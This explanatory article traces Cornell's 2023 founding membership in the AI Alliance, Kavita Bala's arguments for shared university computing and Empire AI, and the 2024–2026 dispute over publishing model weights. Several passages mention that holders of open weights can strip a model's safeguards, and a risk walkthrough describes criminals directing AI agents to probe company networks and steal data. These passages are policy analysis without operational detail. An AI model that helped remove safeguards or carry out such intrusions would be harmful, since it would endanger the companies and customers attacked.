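# Kavita Bala, Cornell and the AI Alliance: open and responsible AI, 2023 to 2026

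## What Cornell joined in December 2023, and who spoke for it

The AI Alliance is a coalition of companies, universities, research institutes and public agencies that promotes open development of artificial intelligence. IBM and Meta launched it on 5 December 2023 with more than 50 other organizations, and Cornell University was a founding member. Krystyn Van Vliet, Cornell's vice president for research and innovation, spoke for the university in a three-sentence statement published with the Alliance's announcement. Kavita Bala, then dean of Cornell's computing college and now the university's provost, gave no statement there, and none has surfaced in the Cornell Chronicle, on the college's website or in the student newspaper, the Cornell Daily Sun. A passing remark may exist, since search engines cover campus news from 2023 thinly, but there is no known evidence of what she thought of the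 Alliance or whether she was involved in the decision to join.

Little can be inferred from Cornell's choice of speaker. Deans spoke for Berkeley and Yale, while heads of research spoke for Cornell and New York University. Berkeley's computing college had also joined in its own name, whereas Cornell joined as a whole university, so a university-wide officer was the natural person to sign.

Bala is a computer scientist who works on computer vision (getting programs to recognize what an image shows) and computer graphics (generating images). She first researched realistic rendering and the modeling of textiles, and later worked on recognizing styles in images and making discoveries in satellite pictures, according to eCornell, the university's online-learning arm. She studied at the Indian Institute of Technology in Bombay and at MIT, co-founded a visual-search startup and chaired Cornell's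 computer science department. She became dean of computing and information science in 2020 and served through 2024 as the first dean of what is now the Cornell Ann S. Bowers College of Computing and Information Science. She also leads the Cornell AI Initiative, which has supported AI research, teaching and policy work across the campuses since 2021, and she became provost on 1 January 2025, according to Concordia's biographical page *Kavita Bala*. In May 2026 she still headed the university's AI leadership team with Thorsten Joachims, the vice provost for AI strategy, according to *Cornell launches AI fellows initiative backed by $1.25 million donor gift* (2026).

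### What "open" can mean

The Alliance entered a debate about foundation models, which are large AI models that a developer trains on broad data and that other people can adapt to many tasks. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it. Training and running a model both take compute, or processing capacity, which developers often count in GPUs, the chips that most AI models run on.

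In 2023, for example, Meta released a language model called Llama 2. If Meta had instead kept the model on its own servers, as OpenAI did with the models behind ChatGPT, people could still have asked it questions, and developers could have built products on it with Meta's permission. But nobody outside the company could have examined its inner workings, and Meta could have restricted or ended the service at any time.

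Meta instead let people download the weights, which makes Llama 2 an open-weight model. A university lab with enough GPUs can run it on its own machines, keep confidential data on site, study the network's internals and train it further on its own material. The lab can also train away the safeguards, and Meta cannot recall the downloaded copies. O'Brien (2023) reported in *Meta and IBM face off against Google and Microsoft* that President Biden's executive order on AI named the removal of safeguards as a security risk of widely available weights.

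The lab cannot find out exactly which texts Llama 2 learned from, or repeat the training with one thing changed, because Meta did not publish the training data. The license also restricts what people may do with the model, which is why some critics told reporters that Meta's models were not open enough, according to Axios' *Open source AI fights back* (2023). Open-source AI is a stricter label, for systems that come with whatever people need to study, change and share them. Computer scientists disagree about what that includes, because source code is enough for ordinary software, but a model's data, training code and license terms matter too. Meta called Llama 2 open source anyway, and Lazzaro (2023), in *Meta and IBM's new AI Alliance wants to redefine the 'open' debate*, quoted researchers who had described that claim as "contested, shallow, and borderline dishonest". Even with a complete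 release, a lab would still need the compute to use it, and Empire AI, New York State's shared computing consortium, exists to ease the shortage of compute.

The Alliance had no definition of "open" when it launched. When Lazzaro asked for one, Sriram Raghavan, IBM's vice president of AI research, said that a working group would develop it and that there were degrees of openness to sort out first.

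### The announcement

IBM's research director gave the reasoning for the coalition in *The future of AI is too important*, a Fortune commentary published on launch day (Gil, 2023). Gil described six months of preparation and a choice between leaving control of AI to a few companies and involving a broad community of institutions. OpenAI's board had just fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days, and Gil took the episode as a warning about leaving the technology to a small group of people.

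In the announcement the members said they planned to start or enhance projects toward six objectives:

1. build benchmarks, evaluation standards and a catalog of vetted safety, security and trust tools;
2. advance open foundation models, including multilingual, multimodal and scientific ones;
3. strengthen the software that AI chips depend on, so that more kinds of hardware become usable;
4. support AI skills and exploratory research, with students and academics taking part;
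5. produce educational material for the public and policymakers on benefits, risks and "precision regulation", a term the announcement left undefined;
6. launch initiatives and host events that encourage safe, open development.

Only the second of these directly concerns releasing models, and it includes no capability threshold or promise about any particular system. The third has obvious appeal for AMD, Intel and Cerebras, chipmakers that joined while Nvidia, the dominant supplier, did not. The fourth would be the easiest for a university to act on.

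The published list of 57 names covers makers of AI tools such as Hugging Face and LangChain, chip and cloud companies, supporters of software frameworks, developers of open models such as Stability AI, and a large group of universities and science agencies that includes CERN, NASA and the US National Science Foundation. Campus Technology's *IBM and Meta Launch Global AI Alliance with Dozens of Partners* (2023) named nine American universities and colleges, including Cornell, and repeated the Alliance's own figures of $80 billion in research and development and 400,000 students. Raghavan spoke to Lazzaro of "millions of students". These totals measure the size of the members but don't show how much money or staff they meant to commit.

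The organization was still mostly a plan. Members would form working groups, and a governing board and a technical oversight committee would follow. In *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance* (Weiss, 2023), Gil said that the details of governance remained open and that the design might lead to an external nonprofit. The alliance was incorporated in 2025. Anthony Annunziata, IBM's director of AI open innovation, said in TechTarget's *IBM, Meta form AI Alliance to promote open AI* that a working group on safety and trust had already started to meet, and that groups on foundational tools and public policy would come next, along with a steering committee. The projects he listed in *Global AI Alliance Aims to Accelerate Responsible and Transparent AI Innovation* (Shein, 2023) included benchmarks for judging open model releases. Members would run their projects autonomously, and others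 could choose whether to join.

As far as the public record shows, Cornell committed to very little by joining. The announcement contains no fee, no minimum contribution of staff or money, no deadline and no pledge to release a model. Whether the founding members signed anything in private is unknown.

The membership terms now on the Alliance's help pages support the same conclusion, though they are weak evidence about 2023 because they date from after the 2025 incorporation. The Alliance charges nothing for membership of its charitable arm (companies that join its separate industry association pay dues) and expects members to give time, talent or other assets to at least one working group or project. It also expects them to attend working-group meetings regularly, according to its page *How are member organizations expected to contribute to the Alliance?*. *What are the criteria for an organization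 to be considered for membership?* adds a general commitment to open science, which applicants can show through open-source contributions, and a willingness to supply money, people, software or compute. None of these pages requires members to release a model. A university could probably meet the terms by sending a few professors to the meetings and letting them work on a shared benchmark.

### Van Vliet's statement and the others

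Van Vliet wrote in similarly loose terms, welcoming the range of participants and perspectives. Van Vliet credited open innovation, which "thrives on experimentation and dialogue", with advances in many fields, including AI, and promised that Cornell would contribute to discussions, technologies and advances, and to "a shared sense of responsibility for positive impact on society".

"Open innovation" can cover published papers, shared code, public datasets and joint projects between companies and universities. Cornell's researchers could support all of these without wanting the weights of the most capable models posted online. Van Vliet did not mention weights, licenses, regulation or any particular model, and colleagues who disagreed about whether the strongest models should be downloadable could all have signed those three sentences. The statement is therefore not enough to show that Cornell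 endorsed open release by joining.

Other universities were no more specific. David Kotz, Dartmouth's provost, said that the college was committed to AI that is "transparent, trustworthy, and serves all humanity". He did not use the word "open", although Dartmouth mentioned a commitment to open science in its own news release. Stacie Bloom, NYU's chief research officer, was excited to connect the university's researchers with so many institutions, including IBM and Meta, and wanted technology that was safe, responsible, accessible and equitable. Van Vliet came closer to endorsing openness than Kotz or Bloom, and was the only one of the three to name it as a cause of progress. Jennifer Chayes, the Berkeley dean, went further and said that open innovation "levels the playing field". John Jenkins, the president of Notre Dame, was more wary, saying that AI could serve the common good or undermine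 it. Unambiguous support for open source came mostly from outside the universities. David Spergel of the Simons Foundation, for instance, called backing open-source code for AI essential both to the science and to ethical use.

Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, said that AI is better when people develop it openly, but added that the Alliance's shared tools and knowledge would help everyone make progress "whether models are shared openly or not". He told Axios more directly that Meta's priority was more open research collaboration, whether or not that produced more open models. If Meta, the company behind Llama 2, would not tie the Alliance to open release, a university vice president's polite remarks probably did not make that commitment either.

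### Who stayed out, and whose interests it served

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business were missing from the list. The first four already had their own industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. Kyle Wiggers of TechCrunch, whose article Low (2023) reposted in *IBM and Meta Form 50 Corp AI Alliance, But To What End*, also noticed that Stanford and MIT were absent, so not all of Cornell's peers had joined. IBM's press office had not explained the gaps by the time Wiggers published. Raghavan replied that the Alliance was concentrating for now on "members that are strongly committed to open innovation and open source AI" and expected more to join. Wiggers doubted that the absent organizations would accept the implication that they lacked this commitment. The two camps also overlapped, because Google and Microsoft belong to the Partnership on AI, an older body that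 was a founding member of the Alliance.

Much of the press saw the launch as a business move. Weiss described it as an apparent attempt to challenge the dominance of OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Amazon. When he asked Gil which "very small number of institutions" had monopolized the conversation about AI, Gil answered, "You know who." Wiggers guessed that Meta wanted influence and that IBM wanted exposure for its generative AI platform, which faced stiff competition from Microsoft and OpenAI. He also pointed out that the Alliance had no deadlines or concrete objectives. Chirag Shah, a professor at the University of Washington, told TechTarget that what he called the cynical view was that Meta had missed its chance to lead in AI and was getting others to sign up alongside it. He still thought an alliance focused on responsible work would be welcome.

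Wai Chee Dimock of Harvard's Center for the Environment made a related complaint in Scientific American's *An Alliance Calling For More Open AI Should Heed Their Own Call*. Dimock argued that companies that ask for openness should be open about their own labor practices and their use of people's data. Within a day of the launch, Meta announced an image generator trained on 1.1 billion Facebook and Instagram photos. But Dimock also thought that Llama might be less unsafe than OpenAI's secretive products, because so many outsiders could inspect it.

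Chris Padilla, IBM's head of government affairs, responded by telling O'Brien that the rivals were the self-interested ones. He said they were raising fears about open source in a "classic regulatory capture approach", an attempt to bend the rules in their own favor, and compared this to Microsoft's old campaigns against free competitors to Windows and Office.

Both accusations are plausible, and they can both be true. Free models help companies that sell services around them and hurt companies that sell access to their own. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had openly acknowledged commercial incentives against open source, along with a longer-term worry about dangerous capabilities. These motives don't settle whether releasing weights is wise, because that depends on the risk.

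They also apply poorly to members such as CERN, NASA or Cornell, which were not selling AI models. Lazzaro asked whether the Alliance might end up benefiting incumbents, but saw some balance in having members like these. Universities stood to gain research support. The National Science Foundation's director said that the Alliance's tools would reach academics through the National AI Research Resource pilot, a federal program of shared computing and data. Gil told Weiss that IBM had committed about $100 million to AI research at universities over five years. Weiss did not list the recipients or report anything to suggest that the money depended on joining the Alliance.

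## Bala's case for university computing and responsible AI, 2024 to 2026

One of Bala's clearest public arguments about AI was for a computing center that New York State's universities would share. She made it in March 2024, three months after Cornell joined the Alliance, in a New York *Daily News* op-ed that she signed with Greg Morrisett, the dean of Cornell Tech (Cornell's New York City campus), Joshua Brumberg of the City University of New York, Stacie Bloom of NYU and Jeannette Wing of Columbia. Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed one in January, and the state had not yet passed the budget that would pay for it.

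They argued that academics are being "priced out of AI research" because it now takes so much compute. They said a computing center that universities oversee would serve the public, whereas private centers serve private interests. They added that universities can have people who know ethics and law work alongside the engineers.

Bala and her co-signers did not discuss open models or the Alliance. The op-ed doesn't show whether they wanted companies to release weights, though people who want more compute for universities might also want this, since a lab can study a downloaded model that it could never afford to train. The signers had a stake in the outcome because their institutions would use the center, and some of those institutions would have to help pay for it. Hochul's plan called for $275 million from the state and $25 million each from Cornell, Columbia, NYU and Rensselaer Polytechnic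 Institute, according to StateScoop's *New York governor Hochul proposes AI research center*.

### Are academics priced out?

The best evidence for the claim comes from *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* by Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024). They selected, from about 650 notable machine-learning models, those in the top quarter for training compute for their period. Academic labs built around 65% of these large models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, teams made up only of industry researchers built around 81% of them. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released that year, companies alone built 16 and universities alone built one.

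These figures show that universities now build few of the largest models, but not that price is the only reason. Besiroglu and colleagues list several others: large clusters need specialist engineers, whom universities rarely employ; many company labs belong to cloud providers and get their computing cheaply; and academics often prefer questions that need less compute, because a small gain on a well-studied problem is worth more to a company than to a scientist. Universities' share could also have fallen while their output held steady or even rose, if companies' output grew faster.

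*Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024), however, suggests that a shortage of people holds AI researchers back more than a shortage of compute. The survey covered people in the United States who had published at leading AI venues or worked in technical AI jobs, and received 410 complete and 123 partial responses. About 90% of respondents called specialized knowledge, talent or skills very or extremely important to their most significant project, while 52% said the same of large amounts of compute. Asked what they would do first if their budget doubled, about half said they would hire people, and about a fifth said they would buy compute. Respondents also rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or staff than for lack of compute, and 43% had not rejected any for lack of compute in the previous two years.

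This weakens the op-ed's argument, but less than it seems to. The respondents who used the most compute worried most about getting enough of it, and academics among them worried more than any other group. Academics were also more likely than industry researchers to report that their needs had outgrown their access. They reported using about as many GPU-hours as people in industry, but a GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour, whether that chip is old and slow or new and fast.

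Asking people whether they feel constrained can understate the shortage of compute. Gelles and Kinoshita themselves suggested in AIhub's *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024) that academics without much compute had already moved into subfields and projects that didn't need it. A researcher who gave up on training language models years ago might truthfully report no shortage today. Bala and her co-signers could fairly count that researcher as priced out, but plenty of academics chose such work because they found it more interesting, and the survey can't separate the two groups.

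The survey is also old, since Gelles and colleagues ran it in mid-2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Its response rate was low, with 533 responses from a list of about 31,000 people, or less than 2%. Talent and compute are not really separate constraints, either. In *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI*, a 2024 policy brief from Stanford, Klyman, Bao and colleagues noted that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs were going into industry by 2020, and argued that better access to compute was one of the attractions.

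There is good evidence that universities have been priced out of building the largest AI models. Klyman and colleagues put Google's computing bill for its Gemini Ultra model at almost $200 million. They also noted that Princeton announced the purchase of 300 H100s, then Nvidia's best GPU, in the same week of 2024 that Meta announced it would buy 350,000. Meta's purchase was more than a thousand times larger, and Princeton has far more money than most universities. On balance, though, "priced out of AI research" is too broad, because much AI research needs only modest hardware and most of the people doing it in 2022 had more pressing problems than computing.

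The federal government tried a similar remedy in January 2024, when the National Science Foundation launched the National AI Research Resource pilot with 10 other federal agencies and 25 companies and nonprofits. Nvidia pledged $30 million in cloud computing and software over two years, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits, as Henshall (2024) reported in *The U.S. Just Took a Crucial Step Toward Democratizing AI Access*. A federal task force had estimated that the full program would need $2.6 billion over six years. Divyansh Kaushik, who advised the task force, told Henshall that Congress would have to authorize and fund the program.

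The connection to the AI Alliance is loose. The foundation meant to pass on the Alliance's tools through the pilot, but companies on both sides of the argument over openness took part. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly all offered access to their models.

### Empire AI

New York funded its own center, Empire AI, a month after the op-ed appeared. Empire AI is a non-profit corporation whose founding members were Cornell, Columbia, NYU, Rensselaer, the state and city university systems and the Simons Foundation's Flatiron Institute. Its funding came to more than $400 million, including a $250 million capital grant from the state, $25 million over ten years for the state university system and more than $125 million from the founding institutions and private donors, according to Governor Hochul's office in *Governor Hochul Launches First Phase of Empire AI* (2024). Three more institutions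 have since joined, and total funding has passed $500 million.

Empire AI's first computer, Alpha, started running at the University at Buffalo in October 2024 on hardware that the Simons Foundation donated. It began with 104 H100 GPUs and grew to 192 GPUs in late 2025, according to *Empire AI*, Columbia University's guide for its researchers. The second, Beta, cost $40 million and has 288 of Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs. Hochul's office called it the most powerful academic research computer in the country in *Governor Hochul Announces Empire AI Beta Fully Online* (2026), and said it had 11 times Alpha's capacity for training AI.

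That multiple is probably a best case. *Empire AI Beta*, another guide for users, from UAlbany, puts the gain in training speed at up to seven times. Beta has 2.8 times as many GPUs as Alpha had at the start, and the consortium charges twice as much for an hour on each. If price reflected performance, Beta would have about five and a half times Alpha's original computing capacity. But price is only a rough guide to performance, and how much faster a newer chip runs depends on the job.

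The same release mentions more than 300 research projects waiting to use Beta. If they all ran at once, each would get about one GPU, no more than a good desktop workstation has, but they don't need to. A research group may spend weeks preparing data and writing code, need many GPUs for a day, and then spend another month on the results. A scheduler can give the whole machine to a few groups at a time, then to others when they finish.

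Empire AI allocates computing time in service units. An hour on an Alpha GPU uses one unit and an hour on a Beta GPU uses two. Columbia University lets each approved project request up to 2,000 units initially, enough to run one Beta GPU for about six weeks or a full rack of 72 for about 14 hours. At 50 cents a unit, 2,000 units cost $1,000, of which Columbia pays half. Groups can apply for more, and those that run out can still use a free queue, where the scheduler may interrupt their jobs to make room for paid jobs.

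Alpha and Beta together supply 6.3 million units a year. Splitting these equally among 300 projects would give each one a 72-GPU rack on Beta for about six days a year. That is plenty for adapting an existing open-weight model, training a small one from scratch or running large numbers of experiments on how models behave. It would be a big improvement for many academics. Klyman and colleagues found that those with any access to compute typically had one to eight GPUs.

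But it is far too little to train a model that competes with the leading companies' systems. In 2024 the startup xAI was already using 100,000 H100s to train a single model. If one hour on an H100 counts as one unit, as it does on Alpha, that cluster would use up the consortium's entire annual supply in less than three days. Beta has narrowed the gap for ordinary research, but the op-ed's complaint still holds for the largest models, and would even if one group had both machines to itself all year.

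Governments can go further than New York has. If each Beta GPU counts as two of Alpha's, Empire AI has the equivalent of roughly 770 H100s, not many more than the 600 that the University of Texas at Austin said in 2024 it would buy for itself. According to Klyman and colleagues, Switzerland's national supercomputing center had more than 10,000 GPUs available to academics that year.

New York's next step is a permanent building in Buffalo for Gamma, a third and larger system. Empire AI once described the building as on schedule for 2026, but in August 2026 Hochul's office expected it by the end of 2027. Officials broke ground on 19 November 2026, and the center should now start operating in late summer 2028, according to the University at Buffalo's *Breaking ground on Empire AI's permanent home* (2026). The delay matters because companies keep buying newer chips in the meantime.

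Another restriction is that neither machine is certified to hold sensitive patient data. This limits their use in medicine, one of the fields politicians mention most often when they praise the project. Columbia University expects part of Beta to qualify in late 2026 or early 2027.

### Whether university computing serves the public

Morrisett made the public-interest argument more fully when Alpha launched. In the statement that Governor Hochul's office published, he said that academics needed modern machines to find uses for AI in areas such as health care and climate adaptation. He said they also needed them to study AI's limits and the technical and policy measures that would make it trustworthy and useful to the public. Michael Kotlikoff, then Cornell's interim president, was vaguer, praising the Simons Foundation's gift and looking forward to research collaborations and to discoveries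 that would benefit society.

Some evidence suggests that academics share more of their work than industry researchers do. Besiroglu and colleagues examined 94 papers that presented new models at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They found that about 81% of all-academic teams had released their code, and estimated that the rate was about 32 percentage points lower for all-industry teams. The sample is small, and releasing code isn't the same as serving the public, but it lets outsiders check the work. Companies have also produced some of the most widely shared tools in the field. Google's language model BERT, for example, became a standard subject of academic study after its release in 2018.

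The op-ed draws a sharper contrast between public and private control than exists at Empire AI. Universities share the board with the state, and the board's chair, Tom Secunda, co-founded Bloomberg and is one of the project's donors. Hochul's office has also promoted the center as a way to create startups and jobs. Empire AI is still not a private venture, but "overseen by universities" describes it only in part.

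It is harder to test whether universities combine technical work with ethics and law. Having a law school on campus doesn't mean that its professors have any say in what the engineers build. Kiran Keshav, who directs Empire AI's research computing, described four projects in *Empire AI Newsletter, June 2026*. Two concerned proteins and one battery materials. The fourth, by Kilian Weinberger at Cornell, aims to make language models safer and more reliable by giving users more control over what they produce. None of the four is about ethics or law, and most apply AI to other sciences, though four examples from a newsletter can't represent hundreds of projects.

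The op-ed's argument gained a stronger example in November 2026, when Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University. More than 80 scientists will work from their home institutions, with support from Empire AI, to test the safety and security of the most advanced models. They will also study how to align models with intended goals and how AI affects biosecurity, according to *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026). Two of Bala's co-signers, Morrisett and Wing, are the interim directors. Wing said society needs protection from AI's potential risks so that the technology "will do no harm" (Keswani, 2026, *Jeannette Wing, executive vice president for research, named co-director of AI safety research center*).

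The op-ed makes a sound case for shared computing, but outside researchers lack access to models as well as compute. The center's GPUs will not let academics inspect a model whose weights a company keeps private. Besiroglu and colleagues therefore recommend independent audits and structured access, in which a company gives approved researchers controlled use of a model. Open weights would also give researchers access, but only to models whose developers release them.

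### Bala's account of the Cornell AI Initiative

By October 2025 Bala was provost and talked about AI mainly as something a university has to organize. Student reporters asked for an update on the Cornell AI Initiative in The Cornell Daily Sun's *SUN EXCLUSIVE* (2025), a long interview with Bala and Kotlikoff, who was by then president. She said the initiative had three parts: research, education and administration.

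Bala distinguished between research "for AI", which develops the technology and considers how it should progress, and research "with AI", which uses it to make discoveries in other fields, such as medicine, physics or sustainability. Bala said that research for AI was not a job for technologists alone, and that lawyers, policy specialists, designers, sociologists, philosophers and ethicists could also contribute. This applied the op-ed's point about combining expertise to a single campus.

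In education, Bala wanted students, faculty and staff to learn how to use AI tools and what "ethical and socially responsible use" involves. Cornell was running workshops and giving grants to instructors who wanted to try AI in their teaching. Bala mentioned a course in which students used AI for Socratic dialogue, in which a questioner probes a student's reasoning. She acknowledged that the tools could hinder the critical thinking Cornell wants its students to develop, and said the work included developing policies on academic integrity.

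The administrative part was the most concrete. A university AI lab was looking at "about 30 to 60 projects" in which a generative AI tool might cut a task from hours a day to minutes. Bala called this an important part of how Cornell would restructure and run itself. She put the federal stop-work orders and terminated grants at about $250 million, Kotlikoff estimated that the government owed Cornell about $80 million more in unpaid reimbursements, and every unit on campus was facing cuts. A provost would understandably want to save staff time under those conditions, but neither Bala nor Kotlikoff discussed what the savings might mean for jobs.

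Bala summed up the approach as "AI on tap, not AI on top", a motto she credited to the colleagues working on AI in teaching. She explained that AI should serve the university's goals in all three areas. In the interview, the motto meant that teachers and staff should decide what they want to achieve and use AI where it helps. It was not about keeping powerful AI under human control, though it might sound that way out of context.

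"Responsible" had a similarly practical meaning. It covered the conduct of people who use AI, and Bala's list of disciplines suggests a broader concern with who gets to shape the technology. She did not say how a developer should test a model before release, when a model might be too dangerous to share, or what to do about systems that could act against their users' wishes or help someone make a weapon. This omission says little about her views, because the interview was mostly about federal funding and campus disputes, and the reporters asked what was new at Cornell without raising these questions. Bala moderated a panel at the university's Olin Lecture in June 2026, but the panelists' remarks are no guide to what she thinks.

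## The dispute over open models, 2024 to 2026

Between 2024 and 2026, companies, security agencies and members of Congress argued more and more about whether developers should publish their models' weights, as open-weight models became more useful to researchers, businesses and criminals.

### The case for publishing weights

Supporters of open models argue that outsiders find faults that a developer misses or has reasons to play down. Outsiders who have the weights can run a million test questions without the company's permission. The structured access that Besiroglu and colleagues recommend is a good reply, because it would let researchers test the model without releasing it to everybody. But few companies would pick their harshest critics, so somebody else would have to choose the researchers.

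Open weights also make experiments easier to repeat. Companies update and retire the models they host, so a scientist checking a two-year-old result may find the model gone. A downloaded copy stays the same. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, counted reproducibility among the benefits of open weights, according to Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). Weights alone don't let anyone repeat the training, though, and a company could keep old versions running for researchers.

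Open models let people who could never afford to train a large model, including most academics, adapt one that somebody else has trained. Many users need a model's output rather than its weights, and hosted services supply this cheaply, but hosted access can disappear. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Nobody could have disabled a copy on a university's own machines this way. Critics of open release can cite the same episode, because it showed that a government can stop a closed model it considers dangerous.

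The broadest argument is about power. If only a handful of companies hold the weights of the best models, those companies decide who may use the models, at what price and for what purposes. A company that publishes its weights gives up much of that control.

### Who still controls "open" AI

In the Nature paper *Why ‘open’ AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) dispute how much open models shift power. They argue that people often apply ideas from free software to AI where they don't fit, and that vague claims about openness draw attention away from how few companies dominate large-scale AI. Someone with a model's weights still lacks most of what is needed to build the next model, because large companies control most of the compute and data. Widder, West and Whittaker (2023) had already complained in an earlier version of the paper, *Open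 (For Business)*, that "open" was often "more aspiration or marketing than technical descriptor".

A lab that downloads Llama 2 still depends on Meta for a successor and probably on Nvidia for chips. If Meta stops releasing its models, the lab is left with an aging one.

The objection is convincing about who can build new models but weaker about who controls existing ones, since a company can't raise the price of a model people have already downloaded. It is also a poor argument for keeping weights closed, because that would leave the same companies with both the data centers and the models.

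David Gray Widder, one of these critics, apparently worked at Cornell, a founding member of the AI Alliance. The preprint's page, which records that Nature had accepted the paper, lists Widder at both Cornell Tech and Carnegie Mellon University but gives no job title. Cornell's membership evidently didn't commit its researchers to the Alliance's view of openness.

Researchers at Stanford have argued that universities should carry open science forward, which is compatible with what Widder and colleagues found. With shared computing such as Empire AI, universities can train smaller models and publish them with the data and code behind them, which is more than many companies offer. A university that only downloads companies' weights would still do its science on terms the companies set.

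### The case against publishing them

Khawam points out that release is permanent, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them. This is a strong reason to test a model before release, though not obviously a reason never to release it. A developer can host a model for some months, see how people misuse it and then decide whether to publish the weights. Closed weights carry a similar danger, because someone could steal and publish them.

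Anyone who holds a model's weights can also remove its safeguards. People get around the safeguards of closed models too, as defenders of open models usually point out. When a company learns of a new trick, though, it can repair its own model but not copies on other people's computers.

No one can monitor what happens on the computers where people run open models themselves. A company that hosts a model can notice that a customer is planning an attack, close the account and call the police. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists poor monitoring and greater scope for customization among the distinctive properties of open models. The privacy is also valuable, for instance to a hospital that works with patient records. Others can catch some misuse, as when a bank blocks a fraudulent payment, but that helps little with harms that nobody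 notices until it is too late.

### Marginal risk, step by step

All three objections would apply even to a harmless model, so they don't show how dangerous a particular release would be. Kapoor and colleagues assess that danger by marginal risk, which is the extra risk from releasing a model openly compared with closed models and existing tools such as web search. A model that explains how to pick a lock adds almost no risk if a search engine finds the same instructions in seconds.

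*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their assessment. Attacks on companies' computer systems are a useful example, because Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

1. Specify the threat. Suppose that a criminal of ordinary skill sets an AI agent to search a company's network for known weaknesses and steal customer data.
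2. Work out the risk without open models. The same criminal could use older hacking tools or buy access to a closed model from an illegal reseller. The NCSC named such resellers alongside "cheap, capable open models", and noted that none of the weaknesses under attack were new.
3. Examine the existing defenses. The NCSC thought that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The agents are also noisy, so defenders can detect them easily, at least until someone designs stealthier ones.
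4. Estimate what open weights add. They make attacks cheaper, and no company can close the attacker's account.
5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against the addition. Companies would not need a new kind of defense, but they would have less room for error, because an agent can find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty. The largest unknown here is how many attackers would switch to closed models if they had no open ones.

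Suppose, to use invented numbers, that criminals carried out 100 of these attacks a month before they had AI agents and 160 a month afterwards. If 45 of the additional 60 would have happened anyway through resold access to closed models, open weights account for only 15. The NCSC described a rise but did not separate the attacks that depended on open models from those that didn't. Its evidence therefore supports the critics of open release in part, because attackers do use open models, but nobody knows how many attacks those models make possible.

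Defenders use AI too. Earlier in November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, and officials had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). But David Chismon, one of the agency's chief technology officers, expects attackers to benefit more than defenders in the short term.

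Kapoor and colleagues found that the research available in 2024 could not establish the marginal risk of open models for threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. They also thought their framework explained why the risk was low in some cases. The lack of evidence does not show that the risk is small or that open models are safe in general.

The method works less well when capabilities rise quickly. An assessment describes the model and the world at the time it is made, but the weights stay available permanently, and people can later combine them with better tools. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese company, could build complete cyber exploits (working methods of breaking into a system) without human help. According to a joint report by the chairmen of two House committees (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), it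 did so about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that its developer had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. A spring assessment that relied on open models being well behind would have been out of date by the fall.

The choice of baseline can also hide a growing risk. If each new open model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release looks acceptable, even though ten of them together may add a lot of risk. Assessors could instead compare each model with what was available on a fixed date, but they would then count abilities that criminals already have as part of its added risk. Even a perfect estimate of marginal risk would not settle how much of it people should accept in return for the benefits.

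### US policy on open weights

NTIA used the concept of marginal risk in a July 2024 study that President Biden had requested by executive order. The agency advised the government to monitor for risks but not to restrict the weights of systems then available, according to NTIA's *FACT SHEET* (2024). Nextgov/FCW's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) reported that the agency considered current evidence a poor guide to future capabilities and said the study offered "relatively little insight" into future models. The advice was reasonable for the models available in 2024, but it isn't evidence that 2026 models are safe to publish.

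President Trump signed a new order on 2 June 2026, and in August the White House showed AI companies a framework for voluntarily submitting advanced models for tests of their cyber capabilities before release. Three people familiar with the framework told Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett that it exempts open-weight models (*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, 2026). Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that it covers closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber capabilities, and that the government might later include open ones if they make a breakthrough. The White House had still not published the text in mid-October, which left the exact coverage unclear, as Conner pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

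Testing before release matters most for open models, because nobody can withdraw them afterwards, so the exemption seems backwards. It makes more sense if open models are well behind closed ones, as Dahlkamp and colleagues reported in August, and a Chinese developer would probably not submit its model to the US government anyway. But Zhipu's September release weakens the assumption that open models are well behind, at least in cybersecurity. The US standards agency, NIST, has since identified that model as the most cyber-capable open-weight release to date. NTIA had recommended this kind of monitoring.

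Companies had lobbied against restrictions shortly before the White House meeting. Constantin (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others signed an open letter in July defending open-weight AI. IBM also signed, according to Combs (2026) in *Nvidia, Microsoft and IBM among companies endorsing open-weight AI models*. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did not sign at first, but OpenAI did later, according to TechRadar's *Open-weighted AI can 'strengthen safety and cybersecurity' and 'accelerate innovation'*. The sides had shifted since 2023, when Nvidia and Microsoft stayed out of the Alliance. Nvidia has a commercial interest in open models because people who run their own models need chips.

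### The breach of Hugging Face

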